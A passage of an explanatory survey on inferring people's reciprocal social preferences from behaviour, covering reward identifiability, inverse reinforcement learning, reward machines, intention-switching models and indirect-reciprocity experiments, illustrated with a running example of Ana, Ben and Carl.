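Ana's behavior at last meetings and in secret separates the selfish model from most of the others, but it doesn't separate values from beliefs. For example, the guilty Ana also looks selfish at a last meeting if she expects Ben to stop helping.

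Accidents are informative only if the observer knows what Ana knows. If Ana sees a refusal but not the reason for it, the effect on her belief depends on the partner's record. A refusal on first meeting lowers her belief from 0.50 to 0.02. After one act of help, a refusal lowers it from 0.66 to 0.50, and after two it makes almost no difference. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this pattern to the importance people attach to first impressions. But an agent whose conditional weight averages over a long record would also forgive a single refusal, so forgiveness alone does not show that beliefs explain the behavior.

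Provocation distinguishes the models more clearly. Suppose Ana refuses a new partner first, and he refuses her in the next round. A weight that follows his acts falls to zero. In the belief model, her belief that he is a reciprocator rises to 0.66, because a reciprocator would refuse her after her refusal and an altruist would not.

In the last row of the table, Ana stops caring about Ben when she learns that he would help anyone, however they treated him, because agents in the belief model value only partners of their own type. Few people would consider that a natural reason to drop a friend. Levine's model avoids this result because its weights rise with the partner's altruism. Anyone testing the belief explanation therefore has to specify which belief matters and how it affects the weight.

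### Why more of the same record doesn't help

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if a person follows the softmax rule in one fixed environment, exactly two kinds of change to the reward function are undetectable from their behavior, even with unlimited data. One adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the person leaves, which Villin and Dimitrakakis also had to deal with. The other moves reward between the possible consequences of an action without changing the average reward.

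The first kind is enough to turn a selfish Ana into one who enjoys helping. Selfish Ana's reward is 3 when Ben helps her and −1 when she helps him, and the two add up if both happen. Ben copies her move from the previous round. Each time Ana helps, she enters the state "I helped last time", and we add a bonus of 3 discounted by the continuation probability of two thirds, which comes to 2. When she leaves that state in the next round, we subtract 3, which cancels the 3 she gets from Ben's help. Her new reward is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 whenever she helps Ben and 0 whenever she refuses.

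One reward function describes someone who wants only Ben's help, and the other describes someone who values only helping him. Both produce the same behavior in every round of this relationship, so an observer can't tell them apart even by knowing exactly how Ana plans and how Ben responds. Skalse and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. An observer who is also unsure how far ahead Ana looks has even more possible explanations to consider.

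The explanations can also combine. Ana might have a welfare weight of one third on Ben and a continuation probability of one third. Her regard then adds 1 to the value of helping him, and his future help adds another 1, for the same total of 2. At their last meeting, this Ana would help half the time.

Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives an example in which this kind of mixture leads to a costly mistake. In an ultimatum game over a sum of 1, a responder treats offers below 0.4 as unfair. *F* is how much the responder dislikes accepting an unfair offer, and *I* is how much they expect to gain later from a reputation for refusing. They accept an unfair offer *s* only if

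$$s > F + I$$

A responder with *F* at 0.15 and *I* at 0.05 behaves exactly like one with the numbers reversed, because both accept only offers above 0.20. A proposer who starts with a 90% belief in the reputation story (*F* at 0.05 and *I* at 0.15) will therefore still hold that belief at 90% after any number of these games. Suppose the two then play a game that both know will not be repeated, so *I* no longer matters, and the responder's *F* is actually 0.15. An offer just above 0.05 has an expected payoff of about 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, slightly better than the 0.85 from a safe offer just above 0.15. The proposer makes the lower offer, the responder rejects it, and both get nothing.

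Clifton argues that identification is harder in strategic settings than when a person acts alone. There are more models to consider, because each player may be modeling the others, who are modeling them in turn. People also have reasons to hide what drives them. A selfish Ana, for example, would like Ben to think she is fond of him.

### Observations that would separate the models

Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data from a single environment leave much the same ambiguity about the reward, and they suggest combining data from several environments. For Ana, this means also observing her after changing the consequences of her choices or what she knows about her partner.

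Experimenters can rule out future gains by using one-shot games with strangers. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* uses an anonymous trust game in which 102 Dutch students dealt with each partner only once. The last-round experiment described earlier rules out future gains for partners who have a history. Neither design shows whether the remaining reciprocity comes from guilt, a changed weight or a belief about the partner's character.

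The guilt model is easy to isolate because it depends on who is ahead. If Ben starts with 4 more units than Ana, refusing to help him only brings her level with him, so she has nothing to feel guilty about. Her chance of helping falls to 1 in 10 under the guilt model but stays at 9 in 10 under a model whose weight depends on his conduct. An experimenter could separate a belief about character from a response to conduct by varying whether a partner's refusal was provoked, or by telling Ana something about the partner unrelated to how he treated her.

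Ordinary records contain a few useful tests by chance, because people make mistakes. When two players always cooperate, nobody can tell tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues faced this problem with their trained programs, which made no mistakes, so they forced one program to deviate in three rounds and recorded how the other responded. Ana's lapses with Ben provide the same kind of test. If he keeps helping after she refuses, a selfish Ana learns that she can get his help without helping him, while an Ana who is fond of him has no reason to change.

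An observer can also ask Ana to compare short sequences of events, such as "I help Ben and the game ends" and "I refuse and the game ends". Skalse and colleagues prove that enough of these comparisons determine the reward of everything that can actually happen. They assume unlimited answers, with errors that follow the softmax rule exactly. But people who state a rule in advance describe themselves as more reciprocal than they are when they play, so Ana's answers may not match her behavior.

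An observer can also use evidence about Ana's other values. De Font-Reaulx proposes writing the value of any outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. Ana's choices in ordinary rounds with Ben reveal only the sum. If the observer already knows how much Ana wants Ben's future help and how much she thinks it depends on her helping him, the observer can subtract that part to estimate how much she values helping him for its own sake.

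### When the ambiguity is harmless

Nobody needs to settle the question if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues use this to test whether a data source is good enough. All four models in the table are adequate for predicting Ana's ordinary rounds or advising her on them, since in each she helps Ben and refuses Carl.

Even when the best act differs between models, one act may be acceptable under all of them. Clifton's proposer could offer just above 0.15. The responder accepts that offer under either model, and the proposer gives up at most 0.10 by making it. Ana has no such compromise at her last meeting with Ben. Helping him is worth 1 more to her than refusing if she cares about him, and 1 less if she was acting for later returns. An adviser with no other evidence would have to choose based on which explanation is more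 likely.

A model that worked well in ordinary rounds can also fail without warning if Ben changes. Suppose he has been returning Ana's help 9 times in 10. One reward function gives her 1 for helping him, whatever he does next. Another gives her 2 if he then returns the help and −8 if he doesn't, which also averages 1. If Ben starts returning help only half the time, the first still averages 1, but the second averages −3. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any action whose consequences become more or less likely, a reward function that fits the old behavior perfectly can give any average value. If the reward can't depend on what happens next, but only on the current state and Ana's own action, this second kind of ambiguity disappears, though the first remains.

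## Learning reward functions that remember

An observer who decides that Ana's regard for her partners really does change still has to work out how it changes, preferably from her behavior alone. A reward that could depend on the past in any way would be too flexible to learn. When each round has four possible outcomes, there are about a million ten-round histories, and most of them will never occur twice. For this reason Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Practical algorithms restrict how the past can affect the reward. Some compress the past into the node of a reward machine. Others model a person as switching between a few ordinary reward functions and infer which one was active at each moment.

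### A machine with two nodes

In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) designed reward machines for engineers who write a reward function by hand and want a learning program to use its structure. A reward machine is an automaton with a finite set of nodes, including a starting node. At each step it receives a label naming the relevant event that just happened. The current node and the label determine both the next node and the reward.

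Suppose each of Ana's rounds starts from the same neutral meeting and ends in one of four outcomes, depending on who helped. If the outcome is the label, two nodes are enough to represent the values account, in which her partner's last move sets how much weight she gives his payoff.

| Partner's standing | Ana's weight on him | Reward for helping | Reward for refusing | Standing after he helps | Standing after he refuses |
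|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | Good | Bad |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | 0 | Good | Bad |

The table leaves out what Ana gets from her partner's move in the same round, because her choice doesn't affect it. Small changes to the machine can represent other kinds of reciprocity. If bad standing were permanent, the machine would describe someone who never forgives. A third node between the two could describe someone who overlooks a first refusal. The same structure can also represent a reputation if the labels record how the partner treated other people.

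Toro Icarte and Klassen note that reward machines have the expressive power of a regular language, so they can handle loops, sequences and conditions. But they can't keep an unlimited running total. If Ana cared about the exact balance of favors between herself and Ben, no finite machine could track it, though a balance capped at five favors either way would need only 11 nodes. A weight that follows a gradually changing belief, as in the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, would have to be rounded to a few levels.

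To use a machine with standard methods, one combines it with the environment. The new state is a pair *(s, u)*, where *s* is the ordinary state and *u* is the current node. The ordinary state changes as before, and the node follows from the label of the new state:

$$p'\big((s',u')\,|\,(s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s'|s,a) & \text{if } u' = \tau(u, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *L(s′)* is the label and *τ* is the rule for moving between nodes. Ana's neutral meeting becomes two states, one with a partner in good standing and one with a partner in bad standing. The reward, averaged over what might happen next, now depends only on the current pair and the action, so it is Markovian again. Rens and Raskin (2020) state in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* that every strategy has the same expected reward in this product as in the original problem. The best strategy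 therefore never needs to remember more than the current node.

The machine also gives Ana a new motive if she plans ahead. She can earn 1 by helping a partner in good standing, but at most 0 with a partner in bad standing, so she has a reason to coax her partners back into good standing. The plain values account avoids this by having her consider only the current round.

### The cost of memory

If Ana deals with ten people, each in good or bad standing, a single machine that tracks them all needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nodes, one for each combination of standings. It also needs 20 labels to record which partner acted and whether he helped. A learner would have to find 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 transitions, each of which could lead to any of the 1,024 nodes.

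Keeping a separate record for each partner avoids this. The same two-node machine runs once per partner, so the learner only has to estimate four transitions and one weight per node, using evidence from every partner. Ten records still hold ten bits of memory, but only the current partner's bit matters when Ana considers one round at a time. This approach assumes that what one partner does doesn't affect how she regards another, so it would fail if she turned against Ben for helping Carl.

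### What a Markovian reward cannot express

One reason to give rewards a memory is that some goals can't be expressed without it. Abel and colleagues consider three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They prove that for each kind there are environments and tasks that no Markovian reward function captures. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markovian reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

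For a similar case, suppose Ana meets Ben and then Carl, and the goal is for her to treat them alike, by helping both or refusing both. With a Markovian reward, the value of each policy is the reward for her choice with Ben plus the reward for her choice with Carl. The two acceptable policies therefore have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, since each total contains all four rewards once. This means the acceptable policies can't both be better than both unacceptable ones. A reward machine solves the problem easily by using its nodes to record how she treated Ben and rewarding her for treating Carl the same way.

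The theorem shows that once a modeler has settled on a state, adjusting the rewards can't always produce the right behavior. It doesn't show that reciprocity needs a history-dependent reward, because the modeler can still add the partner's last move to the state.

Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable Markovian reward. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express a task in each of three classes, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks.

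### Inferring a machine from behavior

Most programs that learn reward machines get to see the rewards. The agent that Rens and Raskin describe collects rewards as it acts, and can restart the environment to try another sequence. An observer of Ana sees only what she does. Topper and colleagues work with behavior alone, and their method searches for the machine that best explains it:

1. The program draws a machine at random, with a given number of nodes and with rewards taken from a given list.
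2. It feeds every recorded history through the machine to find which node was active at each choice. It then solves the product of machine and environment for the long-run value of each action.
3. It scores the machine by how probable the recorded choices are under the softmax rule. A prior favors simple machines, in which most labels bring no reward and leave the node unchanged.
4. It changes some of the machine's entries at random and scores the result. It moves to the new machine if the score is higher, and sometimes even if it is lower.
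5. It repeats this thousands of times, gradually making smaller changes and becoming less willing to accept a lower score, and keeps the best machine it has found.

This kind of search is called simulated annealing. Topper and colleagues first tried changing one entry at a time, but the search got stuck, because getting from a poor machine to a better one often requires several changes at once. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would average over many candidates, but it isn't clear what the average of two automata would be, so they look for a single best machine instead.

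The number of candidate machines grows quickly. For Ana's game, with two nodes, four outcomes and possible rewards of −1, 0 and 1, there are 2⁸ × 3⁸, or about 1.7 million.

Topper and colleagues tested the method in three simulated gridworlds. In the first, a simulated expert had to reach a charging station and dry off with a towel if it got wet on the way. The second was the coffee delivery task from the opening section. In the third, the reward at the office was 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak. They then trained a new agent on each inferred machine.

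| Task | Nodes | Recorded steps | Expert's average reward | New agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 25,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Strong or weak coffee | 4 | 30,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The new agents could beat the expert because they did not share the noise in its choices. Only the machine for the basic coffee task was exactly right. In the first task, the program failed to learn that charging while wet earns nothing, because the expert rarely did it. This mistake did not matter there, since the best route avoided water, but it would matter in a layout where the agent had to cross water.

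Ana's record has the same weakness. If she and Ben each help 97% of the time, only about 6 rounds in 100 are one-sided, and those are the rounds that show how she responds to Ben's refusals and how she makes up for her own.

Topper and colleagues assume that the number of nodes is known, though they say it would be better to learn it. They also assume that the list of possible rewards is known, which is a larger assumption for Ana because those rewards encode the welfare weights that the observer is trying to find. An observer could supply a fine grid of possible weights, but this would add many more candidates. Topper and colleagues did not directly compare their method with the one earlier method that solves roughly the same problem, because they estimated that it would take weeks or months.

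### When behavior determines the machine

Finding a reward machine that fits the behavior doesn't show that it is the right one. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) work out what can be learned about the machine from behavior. They give the learner the environment, the labels, an upper limit on the number of nodes, and the exact probability of each action in each state after every sequence of labels up to some length.

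If someone acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. Ana helps 9 times in 10 at the meeting after a partner helps and 1 time in 10 at the meeting after he refuses, so her machine needs at least two nodes. The program collects all such pairs of histories and passes them to a logical constraint solver. The solver looks for a machine with one node, then two, and so on until it finds one that satisfies every constraint. An ordinary IRL method then fills in the rewards.

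Shehab and colleagues prove that this works if the histories are long enough, where long enough means

$$|S| \times u_{\max}^2$$

steps. Here *|S|* is the number of states and *u*<sub>max</sub> is the limit on nodes. The machine the program finds will then produce the same behavior as the true one after histories of any length. Ana's game has five states, the meeting and the four outcomes, so with at most two nodes 20 steps are enough, which is ten rounds. For the machine that tracks ten partners jointly, the same formula gives about 52 million steps.

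Histories much shorter than the formula gives are often enough to identify the machine. In one test, a simulated robot patrolled four rooms in order, in an environment with 16 states. The formula gives 256 steps, but histories of six steps identified the machine, apart from the names of its nodes.

Agents with different values can behave identically. In another test, a robot that stacked blocks in the right order earned a reward of 1 at every later step, while one that passed through a forbidden arrangement got a small reward and then nothing. Both robots acted at random from then on, because nothing they did could change their rewards. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted this behavior, and the smallest had three. Similarly, if Ana could no longer do anything for Ben or Carl, her behavior wouldn't show that she still cared about one of them.

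The method also assumes that behavior depends on the past only because the reward does. Suppose Ana is selfish and Ben plays grim trigger. She helps until one of them refuses, then stops because he won't help again. If the learner's model of the environment omits Ben's memory, the learner will attribute her behavior to a two-node reward. If the state instead records whether cooperation has broken down, Ana always acts the same way in the same state, and no second node is needed. In a later paper, the researchers distinguish between using memory to infer something one can't observe and using it to keep track of a goal that depends on earlier events. Their methods are meant to uncover the second use. Whoever defines the state therefore has to resolve the ambiguity between values, strategy and beliefs before learning starts.

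The guarantee requires exact probabilities, but real data give only estimates. A few rounds are enough to distinguish a probability of 90% from one of 10%, but real differences can be much smaller. Experienced players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated 33% of the time after rounds in which only their partner had defected, and 38% after rounds in which only they had defected. Distinguishing those rates reliably would take about 1,400 rounds of each kind. Unless the method allows for estimation error, it would also create spurious nodes from small chance differences. According to the later paper, the researchers have since extended the known-label method to handle this error.

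### Learning what counts as a refusal

Nobody has labeled the events of Ana's life as "helped" or "refused", and she may or may not see a late reply as a refusal. Similarly, someone has to give the Charness–Rabin model a rule for what counts as misconduct.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the labels together with the reward machine. The same length of history is still sufficient. In the patrol task, the program was given only which of 16 cells the robot was in, and it recovered both the grouping of cells into rooms and the order of the patrol, up to renaming.

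Doing this exhaustively for histories of nine steps in the patrol task produced 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different nodes, and storing them took about 25 gigabytes. A selective version looks for pairs that split the remaining candidate machines about evenly, and checks the robot's behavior only for those. It needed 0.3 million pairs and took about an hour, compared with two hours for the exhaustive version. In 29 of 30 trials, it narrowed the candidates down to the correct answer.

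To check a pair, the learner must find out how the robot would act after a history the learner chooses. The nearest equivalent with a person is to ask them. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, show that a program can learn a machine by asking a teacher which of two sequences is better. The program also sometimes proposes a complete machine, which the teacher either accepts or corrects by supplying a sequence the machine gets wrong, along with the correct value. The program is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machine, and the number of questions grows only polynomially.

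Ana could probably compare two short stories about Ben, but she could hardly inspect an automaton for mistakes. A second version checks a sample of sequences instead, and finds an automaton that is very probably close to correct. Hsiung and colleagues tested both versions with teachers who always answered consistently, but people don't always do so.

### Rewards that switch

In a reward machine, only a specified event can change the reward. A looser approach assumes that a person or animal has several reward functions, called intentions, and switches between them for reasons the observer can't see. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) presents a method of this kind called hierarchical inverse Q-learning, developed mainly to study animals.

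Suppose Ana has two intentions, one in which she values her partner's gains and one in which she doesn't. The program starts with guesses for both reward functions and for the chance of switching from each intention to the other. For every recorded choice, it then computes the probability that each intention was active, using that choice and the ones before and after it. It uses those probabilities to re-estimate the chances of switching. It also re-estimates each intention's reward function, weighting each choice by the probability that it belongs to that intention. The program repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

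The program can calculate the rewards directly, without a search. Under the softmax rule with *σ* at 1, the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their long-run values. If Ana helps 9 times in 10 under one intention, helping is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than refusing. The program subtracts the part of that difference that comes from later rounds, which leaves the difference in reward.

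This method predicted the behavior of a simulated agent and of mice in a maze better than an earlier method in which the reward changed gradually.

### Switchers in public goods games

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied the method to people. It pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in public goods games of 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. After each round, participants learned the others' average contribution.

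Hausladen and colleagues first grouped participants by the shape of their contributions over time. Two people who gave generously and then suddenly stopped ended up in the same group, even if one stopped in round 3 and the other in round 8. The researchers then fitted hierarchical inverse Q-learning to each group, treating the others' average contribution as the state and the participant's own contribution as the action. Adding a second intention improved the fit most, and the two intentions corresponded to cooperating and defecting.

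Some groups kept to one intention, as free riders or steady cooperators. But 21.4% of participants belonged to groups that Hausladen and colleagues call Switchers, who changed intention in 39% to 48% of rounds. Switchers' contributions were only weakly correlated with those of others (*r* = 0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else). Squaring these correlations shows that others' contributions account for about 2% of the variation in what Switchers gave and about 17% for the other participants.

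Switching is therefore different from reciprocity, and in this study the people who switched most were the least responsive to others. In the model, the chance of a switch depends only on which intention is active, so Ana is just as likely to stop caring about Ben after he helps her as after he refuses. If her intentions did depend on her partners' conduct, an observer might notice afterward that the inferred switches followed refusals, but the model couldn't use this pattern to predict the next switch. A person can also reciprocate without switching. The state includes the others' contributions, so a single intention can reward giving when others give and keeping when they don't.

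It is also doubtful that Switchers have intentions in any strong sense. If someone switches with probability one half in every round, their next intention is independent of their current one, as if they had flipped a coin. Hausladen and colleagues interpret the pattern as active experimentation, partly because it was rarer in longer games. When games lasted 7 rounds, 41% of participants were Switchers. The share was 34% for games of 10 rounds and 10% for games of 20, and the longest games, of 30 rounds, had no Switchers at all. But the data are pooled from existing studies, which may have differed in more than game length. The groups are also loose, with 27% of participants in the 10-round games closer to another group than to their own.

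Another group's behavior looks more like reciprocity. Its members gave almost everything at first, then abruptly stopped giving for good, which could happen in any round. Hausladen and colleagues compare this to grim trigger and suggest that something in the other players' behavior set it off. Their method doesn't identify the trigger, so it doesn't show how low others' contributions had to fall before these members stopped giving.

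### Letting history drive the switches

Two newer methods make switching depend on events. SWIRL (Ke and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance of a switch depend on the current state and the reward depend on a fixed number of recent states. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* that the number of state combinations grows quickly as more states are remembered. In a maze with 127 locations, remembering two gives 127² = 16,129 combinations.

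Their own method, PRISM, replaces the fixed window with a small recurrent neural network. The network reads the record step by step and updates an internal summary, so nobody has to specify in advance which events matter or for how long. At each step, the network outputs a probability for each intention. PRISM multiplies this by the probability of the observed action under that intention, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It then re-estimates the rewards as in hierarchical inverse Q-learning.

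Sheng and colleagues tested PRISM on a simulated agent that became frustrated. Each time the agent hit a barrier, its chance of giving up and heading home rose by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. A chain that doesn't depend on history can't represent this. PRISM's inferred intentions tracked the hidden frustration, and it predicted behavior best, though hierarchical inverse Q-learning came close. On one measure of error in recovering the agent's values after it gave up, PRISM scored 5.60 and hierarchical inverse Q-learning scored 6.12. The right kind of memory therefore brought a fairly small gain, even in an environment designed to require it.

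The other main test used records of ten thirsty mice exploring the 127-location maze. PRISM found three intentions, which Sheng and colleagues identify as seeking water, going home and exploring. On held-out data, PRISM scored −0.65 and SWIRL scored −0.73 (closer to zero is better). The comparison may unfairly favor PRISM, because its network's input at each step includes the action the mouse took at that step. The score may therefore reflect how well PRISM explains a finished record more than how well it predicts the next move. Sheng and colleagues say that PRISM works only on complete records and can't yet follow intentions in real time, which an assistant working for Ana would have to do.

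In principle, PRISM could learn that Ana stops caring about a partner when he refuses her, or subtler patterns such as resentment that builds slowly. But any such pattern would be spread over the network's roughly 50,000 parameters, where it would be much harder to read than in a two-node machine.

### Data, overfitting and transfer

| Method | What sets the current reward | What the modeler must supply | Tested on |
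|---|---|---|---|
| Topper and colleagues | A node that changes with labeled events | Labels, number of nodes, possible rewards | Simulated agents |
| Shehab and colleagues, known labels | A node that changes with labeled events | Labels, limit on nodes, action probabilities | Simulated agents |
| Shehab and colleagues, unknown labels | A node that changes with learned events | Limit on nodes, action probabilities | Simulated agents |
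| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | A hidden chain that ignores events | Number of intentions | Simulated agents, mice, people |
| SWIRL | A hidden chain that depends on the state, plus recent history | Number of intentions, length of history | Mice |
| PRISM | A network that reads the whole record | Number of intentions | Simulated agents, mice, robot arms operated by people |

All of these methods need more data than one relationship usually provides. Topper and colleagues used 10,000 to 30,000 steps to find machines with three or four nodes, and the mouse records contain 119,000. In the favor-exchange experiment of Cabral and colleagues, even the pairs who stayed together longest had only about a hundred rounds. An observer would therefore have to pool data from many people and assume that they share a machine, or that there are a few types with one machine each. Grouping the Zurich students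 into types predicted their behavior in other games as accurately as using separate weights for each student.

Adding nodes or intentions nearly always improves the fit to the data at hand, so a method needs some way to limit them. Shehab and colleagues take the smallest machine that satisfies all the constraints, and Topper and colleagues favor simple transitions. PRISM's score kept improving even on held-out data as the number of intentions rose to six, the most that Sheng and colleagues tried. They chose fewer because the additional intentions no longer matched any behavior they could name. A network of PRISM's size would have about one parameter for every decision in the public goods data.

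The families differ most in how well they carry over to new circumstances. Suppose Ana's current partners refuse 1 time in 10, and each refusal puts the partner in bad standing. A reward machine learns the rule that a refusal causes the change. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning learns only that her regard for a partner drops about 10% of the time. If she moves to a job where people refuse half the time, the rule still holds, but the 10% estimate is wrong. A single fixed weight had the same problem, because its value depended on the proportion of Bens and Carls in the data.

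However, a machine carries over to a new setting only if its labels keep their meaning there. Declining a favor may be a slight among friends but ordinary between competing firms. The new setting may also use parts of the machine that the old data never tested, as with the agent that didn't know about charging while wet. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markovian reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them.

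### Reciprocity machines from human play

A reciprocity machine learned from people would show which of a partner's acts change the weight a person gives to that partner's welfare, by how much, and what restores it. The reward machine research described here doesn't include one, since all its experts are simulated and its tasks are errands, patrols and stacking blocks.

The closest result to a reciprocity machine learned from human play is probably the grim-trigger-like group that Hausladen and colleagues found. They believe they are the first to recover such a pattern from human play without specifying possible strategies beforehand. But the result is a pattern of contributions with two inferred intentions, without labeled events that lead from one to the other or an estimate of how much the participants valued each other's gains. Someone may have learned a reciprocity machine from human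 play, but if so, it has not become a standard result.

Economists have long fitted automata to behavior in repeated games, but they use them to represent strategies. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger, for example, can each be written as a machine with two nodes that selects an action. A reward machine would instead select a weight at each node, and the action would follow from that weight, so the same weights should predict what a person does when the amount they give up by helping changes. The 12 prisoner's dilemma experiments that Backhaus and Breitmoser reanalyzed contain almost 145,000 decisions, which is probably enough to fit a small machine to each of a few types of player. Because the payoffs differed across these experiments, a researcher could fit the machine to some of the games and test whether its weights predict cooperation in the others. A strategic player would also respond to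 the payoffs, however, so a good prediction wouldn't by itself show that the weights were real.

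## Reputation: responding to how someone treated others

So far Ana has judged Ben and Carl by how they treated her, but she can judge a stranger only by what she has seen or heard of how they treated others. Models of indirect reciprocity divide her response into two rules. An assessment rule turns a person's conduct into a reputation, usually good or bad, and an action rule determines whether she helps someone with a given reputation. Researchers mostly study these rules in a donation game, in which a donor decides, while others watch, whether to give something up so that a recipient gains more than the donor loses.

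Ana's welfare weights are part of the action rule, because they determine how much more she will do for someone with a good reputation. The assessment rule determines who has a good reputation, so two people with identical weights can treat the same stranger differently if they assess the stranger's past differently.

### Does Ana lose her good name?

*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed that natural selection can favor helping those who have helped others. Under its assessment rule, image scoring, a person gains a point for each act of help and loses one for each refusal, whatever the reason.

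Suppose Carl has a bad reputation, and Ana refuses to help him in front of other people. Under image scoring, this hurts her reputation as much as refusing Ben would. Under an older rule called standing, she keeps her good reputation, because people lose theirs only by refusing to help someone who has a good one. She also keeps it under stern judging, where helping someone with a bad reputation is itself bad (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006, *Stern-Judging*). Under shunning, she gets a bad reputation whether she helps Carl or not.

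Under all four rules, helping a good recipient is good and refusing to help one is bad. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* therefore describes each rule with two numbers, the chance of earning a good reputation by helping a bad recipient and the chance of earning one by refusing to help a bad recipient.

The choice of rule also changes what a selfish person would do. Suppose Ana cares only about her own payoffs, and a good reputation will bring her 2 more in future help than a bad one. Helping Ben lowers her payoff by 1 but protects her good reputation, so with the noise *σ* at 0.455 she helps him 9 times in 10. The table shows what she does about Carl.

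| Assessment rule others use | Her name if she helps Carl | Her name if she refuses | Chance that a selfish Ana helps Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 9 in 10 |
| Standing | Good | Good | 1 in 10 |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | About 1 in 700 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 1 in 10 |

Under standing, concern for her own reputation fully explains how Ana treats both men, but under image scoring it can't explain why she refuses Carl. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) describe it as a weakness of image scoring that nobody has an incentive to turn away a person with a low score. The missing incentive could be useful to an observer, though, because if Ana lives among image scorers and still refuses Carl in public, she probably has some reason other than her reputation.

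In 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa reported a search of 4,096 combinations of assessment and action rules. The assessment rules could judge a donor by the act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation, which gives eight cases to label good or bad. Eight combinations, now called the leading eight, kept cooperation high and stable. All of them label helping a good person as good and refusing to help one as bad, and they let a good person refuse to help a bad one without losing their good reputation. These requirements settle five of the eight cases and leave three open, which gives 2³ = 8 assessment rules. Standing and stern judging are among them, but image scoring and shunning are not. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* derives the same eight mathematically and extends the analysis to several kinds of error, still assuming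 that everyone shares the same opinion of each person.

### Helping with and without an audience

Wedekind and Milinski (2000) ran the first experimental test in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms, each acting as donor and as recipient in six rounds. Giving cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4. The students knew that recipients could not repay their donors directly, and donors could see all of the recipient's earlier decisions. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who received money had higher average scores than those who didn't.

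Those donors were also building reputations, so they may have given for strategic reasons. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) separated this motive from indirect reciprocity in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*. Their 80 students in Zurich played 80 rounds in which helping cost 6 points and gave the recipient 15. For half the rounds, each student had a public score showing how often they had helped in their last five turns as donor. In the other half, nobody else could see their score.

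When the recipient's score was public, donors with public scores helped twice as often as donors with private scores (74% versus 37% of the time). Twenty of the students never helped unless their own score was public.

But donors with private scores, who had nothing to gain from helping, still favored recipients with good records. In the statistical model that Engelmann and Fischbacher fitted, a typical donor with a private score helps 11% of the time if the recipient helped in two of the last five turns, and 57% of the time if the recipient helped in all five. A typical donor with a public score helps more often in both cases, 56% and 86% of the time, but the recipient's record makes less difference.

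Engelmann and Fischbacher think Levine's model explains this best. Rabin's model explains these donors' behavior only if they suspect the recipient once helped them, whereas in Levine's model a record of helping anyone is evidence of altruism. Levine's model also implies that donors should treat a recipient whose score they can't see like an average one. Donors came close to doing so. Those with private scores helped such recipients 32% of the time.

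### Acts or reasons

Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people excuse a justified refusal. They placed a player secretly instructed always to refuse in each group of six participants. Anyone using standing should forgive a person for refusing this player, while an image scorer should not. Participants who had refused the player were themselves refused almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. They also refused other people less often, as if to repair their reputations.

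*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) suggests that standing requires too much information. To know whether a refusal was justified, Ana has to know whether the recipient deserved help. That depends on whether the recipient's own refusals were justified, and so on back through the history. Missing one event can leave her unable to tell whether the refusal was justified, whereas missing a few hardly changes a score of +15.

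People consider reasons when they have the relevant facts. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked 600 people in Japan to rate donors in one of three scenarios: a restaurant worker asked to take over a night shift, a neighbor asked for advice, and a player in a giving game. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9.

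| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
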